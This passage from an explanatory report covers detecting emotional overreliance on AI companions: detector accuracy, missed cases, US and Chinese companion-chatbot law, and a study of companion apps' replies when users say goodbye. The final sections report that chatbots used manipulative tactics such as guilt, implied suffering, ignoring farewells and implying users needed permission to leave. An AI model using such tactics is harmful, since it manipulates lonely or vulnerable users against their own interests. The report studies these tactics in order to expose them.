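| At least three in four, if the detector misreads 1% of other users every week | 4,752 | about 10,400 | 31% |

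Moving from one week to three raises precision from 5% to 91%, but the system then misses more than half of overreliant users in any four-week period. The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it because a detector will keep misreading a person's habitual jokes.

Combining signs helps with this problem if the signs have different causes. A person who jokes about dying without ChatGPT isn't especially likely to report missing work because of using it. But two signs that both reflect an emotional way of writing will tend to produce errors for the same people, so a long list of affectionate phrases would be a poor substitute for one plain statement about losing control.

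These figures support using wording patterns to gently adjust the AI's replies, where even a precision of 31% may be tolerable, but not to do anything harsher, such as restricting an account or alerting a relative.

### When monitoring misses people

If monitoring misses someone, the consequences can be very serious. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. His mother alleges that before his suicide he had grown very attached to a Character.AI character, which he saw as a romantic partner, and had withdrawn from his life offline. The allegations don't establish what caused his death, but they describe the kind of history of combined attachment and withdrawal that a system looking at single messages would likely miss.

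Existing systems can also miss much plainer signs. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes a test of more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but the parents' side received no alerts. A system that misses direct statements about suicide may also miss a gradual increase in reliance. However, because the accounts were new, a system that sends alerts only after detecting a pattern would have had little history to use.

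Monitoring may also lead users to change what they write. Once Nadia notices that the assistant brings up her sister whenever she says nobody understands her, she may stop saying it. She could put the same feelings into a story, which the system ignores, or take them to an app with no such rules. The users who most want to keep their relationship with the assistant as it is have the most reason to do this.

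If users changed their wording to avoid detection, the markers that work best now would become less reliable. These are explicit statements, which language models recognise well but users can most easily leave out. Platform totals would also be harder to interpret. If statements of need fell after a company introduced referrals, users might need the assistant less, or they might have learned not to say so. Researchers don't seem to have measured how much users change their wording when they know that a company is looking for signs of reliance. A company could survey some users confidentially about their reliance before and after introducing referrals, and check whether the link between their wording and their answers weakens.

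### When help feels like a diagnosis

Suggesting professional support to someone who doesn't need it can hurt them. A person who has just confided in an assistant may feel judged, particularly if they are lonely but otherwise well. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users credited chatbots with reducing their loneliness or suicidal thoughts. If an assistant treats every bond with an AI as a symptom, it may drive people away from something that helps them.

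A sudden change in the AI's manner can upset users. Nguyen and colleagues saw this in some of the donated chats when the AI stepped out of its expected role. They also cite research on the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate, which users described as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems. Abruptly cutting off an attached user to protect them could therefore cause the separation distress that monitoring should help prevent.

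Companies could avoid some of this harm by giving users control. An app could explain what triggers a change, let adults turn off everything except crisis information, and ask users in a calm moment what it should do if they began to rely on it too much. Nadia might choose a reminder to ring her sister, which would be less intrusive than a referral. She would also be less likely to try to avoid triggering a rule she had written herself.

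### What the law requires

American laws on companion chatbots focus on suicide and on reminding users that they are talking to a machine. None of the main provisions in California's or New York's laws requires companies to measure emotional reliance.

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator must have a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

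From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. This duty to track totals covers only suicide risk. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Legislators removed a provision from an early version of the bill that bore more directly on overreliance. It would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use the chatbot more.

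New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, similarly requires operators of AI companions to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. Operators must also notify users of any age that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Many attached users already know that their companion isn't human, so the notice probably won't reduce their attachment much.

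Chinese regulators drafted rules that come much closer to monitoring for reliance. Providers would assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the product, as long as they protected privacy, according to a February analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. When providers identified "extreme emotions or addiction", they would have to intervene. The measures included reminders that the user is talking to an AI and periodic suggestions to take a break.

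The draft didn't settle how providers should measure dependence or how accurate the measurement should be, which are the hardest parts. Without a standard of accuracy, a duty to act on "addiction" could encourage providers to flag people freely to protect themselves. The duty would also require them to make the kind of inference about individuals that European data-protection law restricts.

*New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that the final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, took effect on 15 July 2026. Regulators can revise a draft before they adopt it, so the draft's wording on dependence is evidence of what they wanted, but not necessarily of what providers must now do. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says providers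 must also file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Assessing a whole service requires less certainty about any one person than identifying addicted users, as the draft required.

### Using a goodbye to keep people talking

A company can also use signs of attachment to increase that attachment. The clearest evidence is a working paper by Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp on how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* describes the study.

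The researchers first found that between 11% and 20% of users, depending on the dataset, explicitly said goodbye before leaving. On some apps, more than half did so after longer conversations. Farewells are therefore a common signal that an app can recognise without a sophisticated classifier. They also come just as a company that earns money from engagement is about to lose the user's attention.

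De Freitas and colleagues then examined conversations from six popular apps. In more than 37% of the conversations in which users announced that they were leaving, the chatbot used at least one of six manipulative tactics:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- offering a reason to stay, such as a selfie
- implying that it would suffer if the user left
- pressing the user with questions
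- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye
- implying that the user needed its permission to go

Five of the six apps used such tactics. Compared with replies that contained no manipulation, all six tactics kept people on the app longer and led them to send more messages. The largest increase in engagement after the goodbye was 14-fold, but that could still mean a modest amount of talk, since people normally write very little after saying goodbye. Going from an average of half a message to seven, for example, would be a 14-fold increase.

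Some of the more aggressive replies left participants angry, guilty or creeped out, so people didn't necessarily stay because they were enjoying themselves. De Freitas says the tactics worked on a general population after only five minutes of interaction, so they don't depend on a long-standing bond. He also warns companies that some of the tactics could drive away users or lead to lawsuits.

The study shows that a marker much too weak for safety work may still be good enough for manipulation. Developers who want their app to refer dependent users to a counsellor have to worry about everyone it refers by mistake, whereas developers who want to keep lonely users talking lose little if their app also pesters people who aren't lonely.

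Manipulation by a chatbot can also distort safety monitoring. If a chatbot pleads with a user to stay and the user writes for another half hour, a system that analyzes only the user's messages may record a failed attempt to leave. This would look like compulsive use, although the chatbot caused at least part of it. Safety monitoring therefore needs to include the chatbot's messages too, even though counts of affectionate wording should include only the user's.

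China's draft rules required emotional companionship services to let users leave without hurdles and to stop as soon as they asked. A regulator could check compliance by opening test accounts, saying goodbye a few hundred times after conversations of different lengths, and counting how often the chatbot tried to stop the tester from leaving. This wouldn't require reading anyone's private chats or deciding which users are attached.
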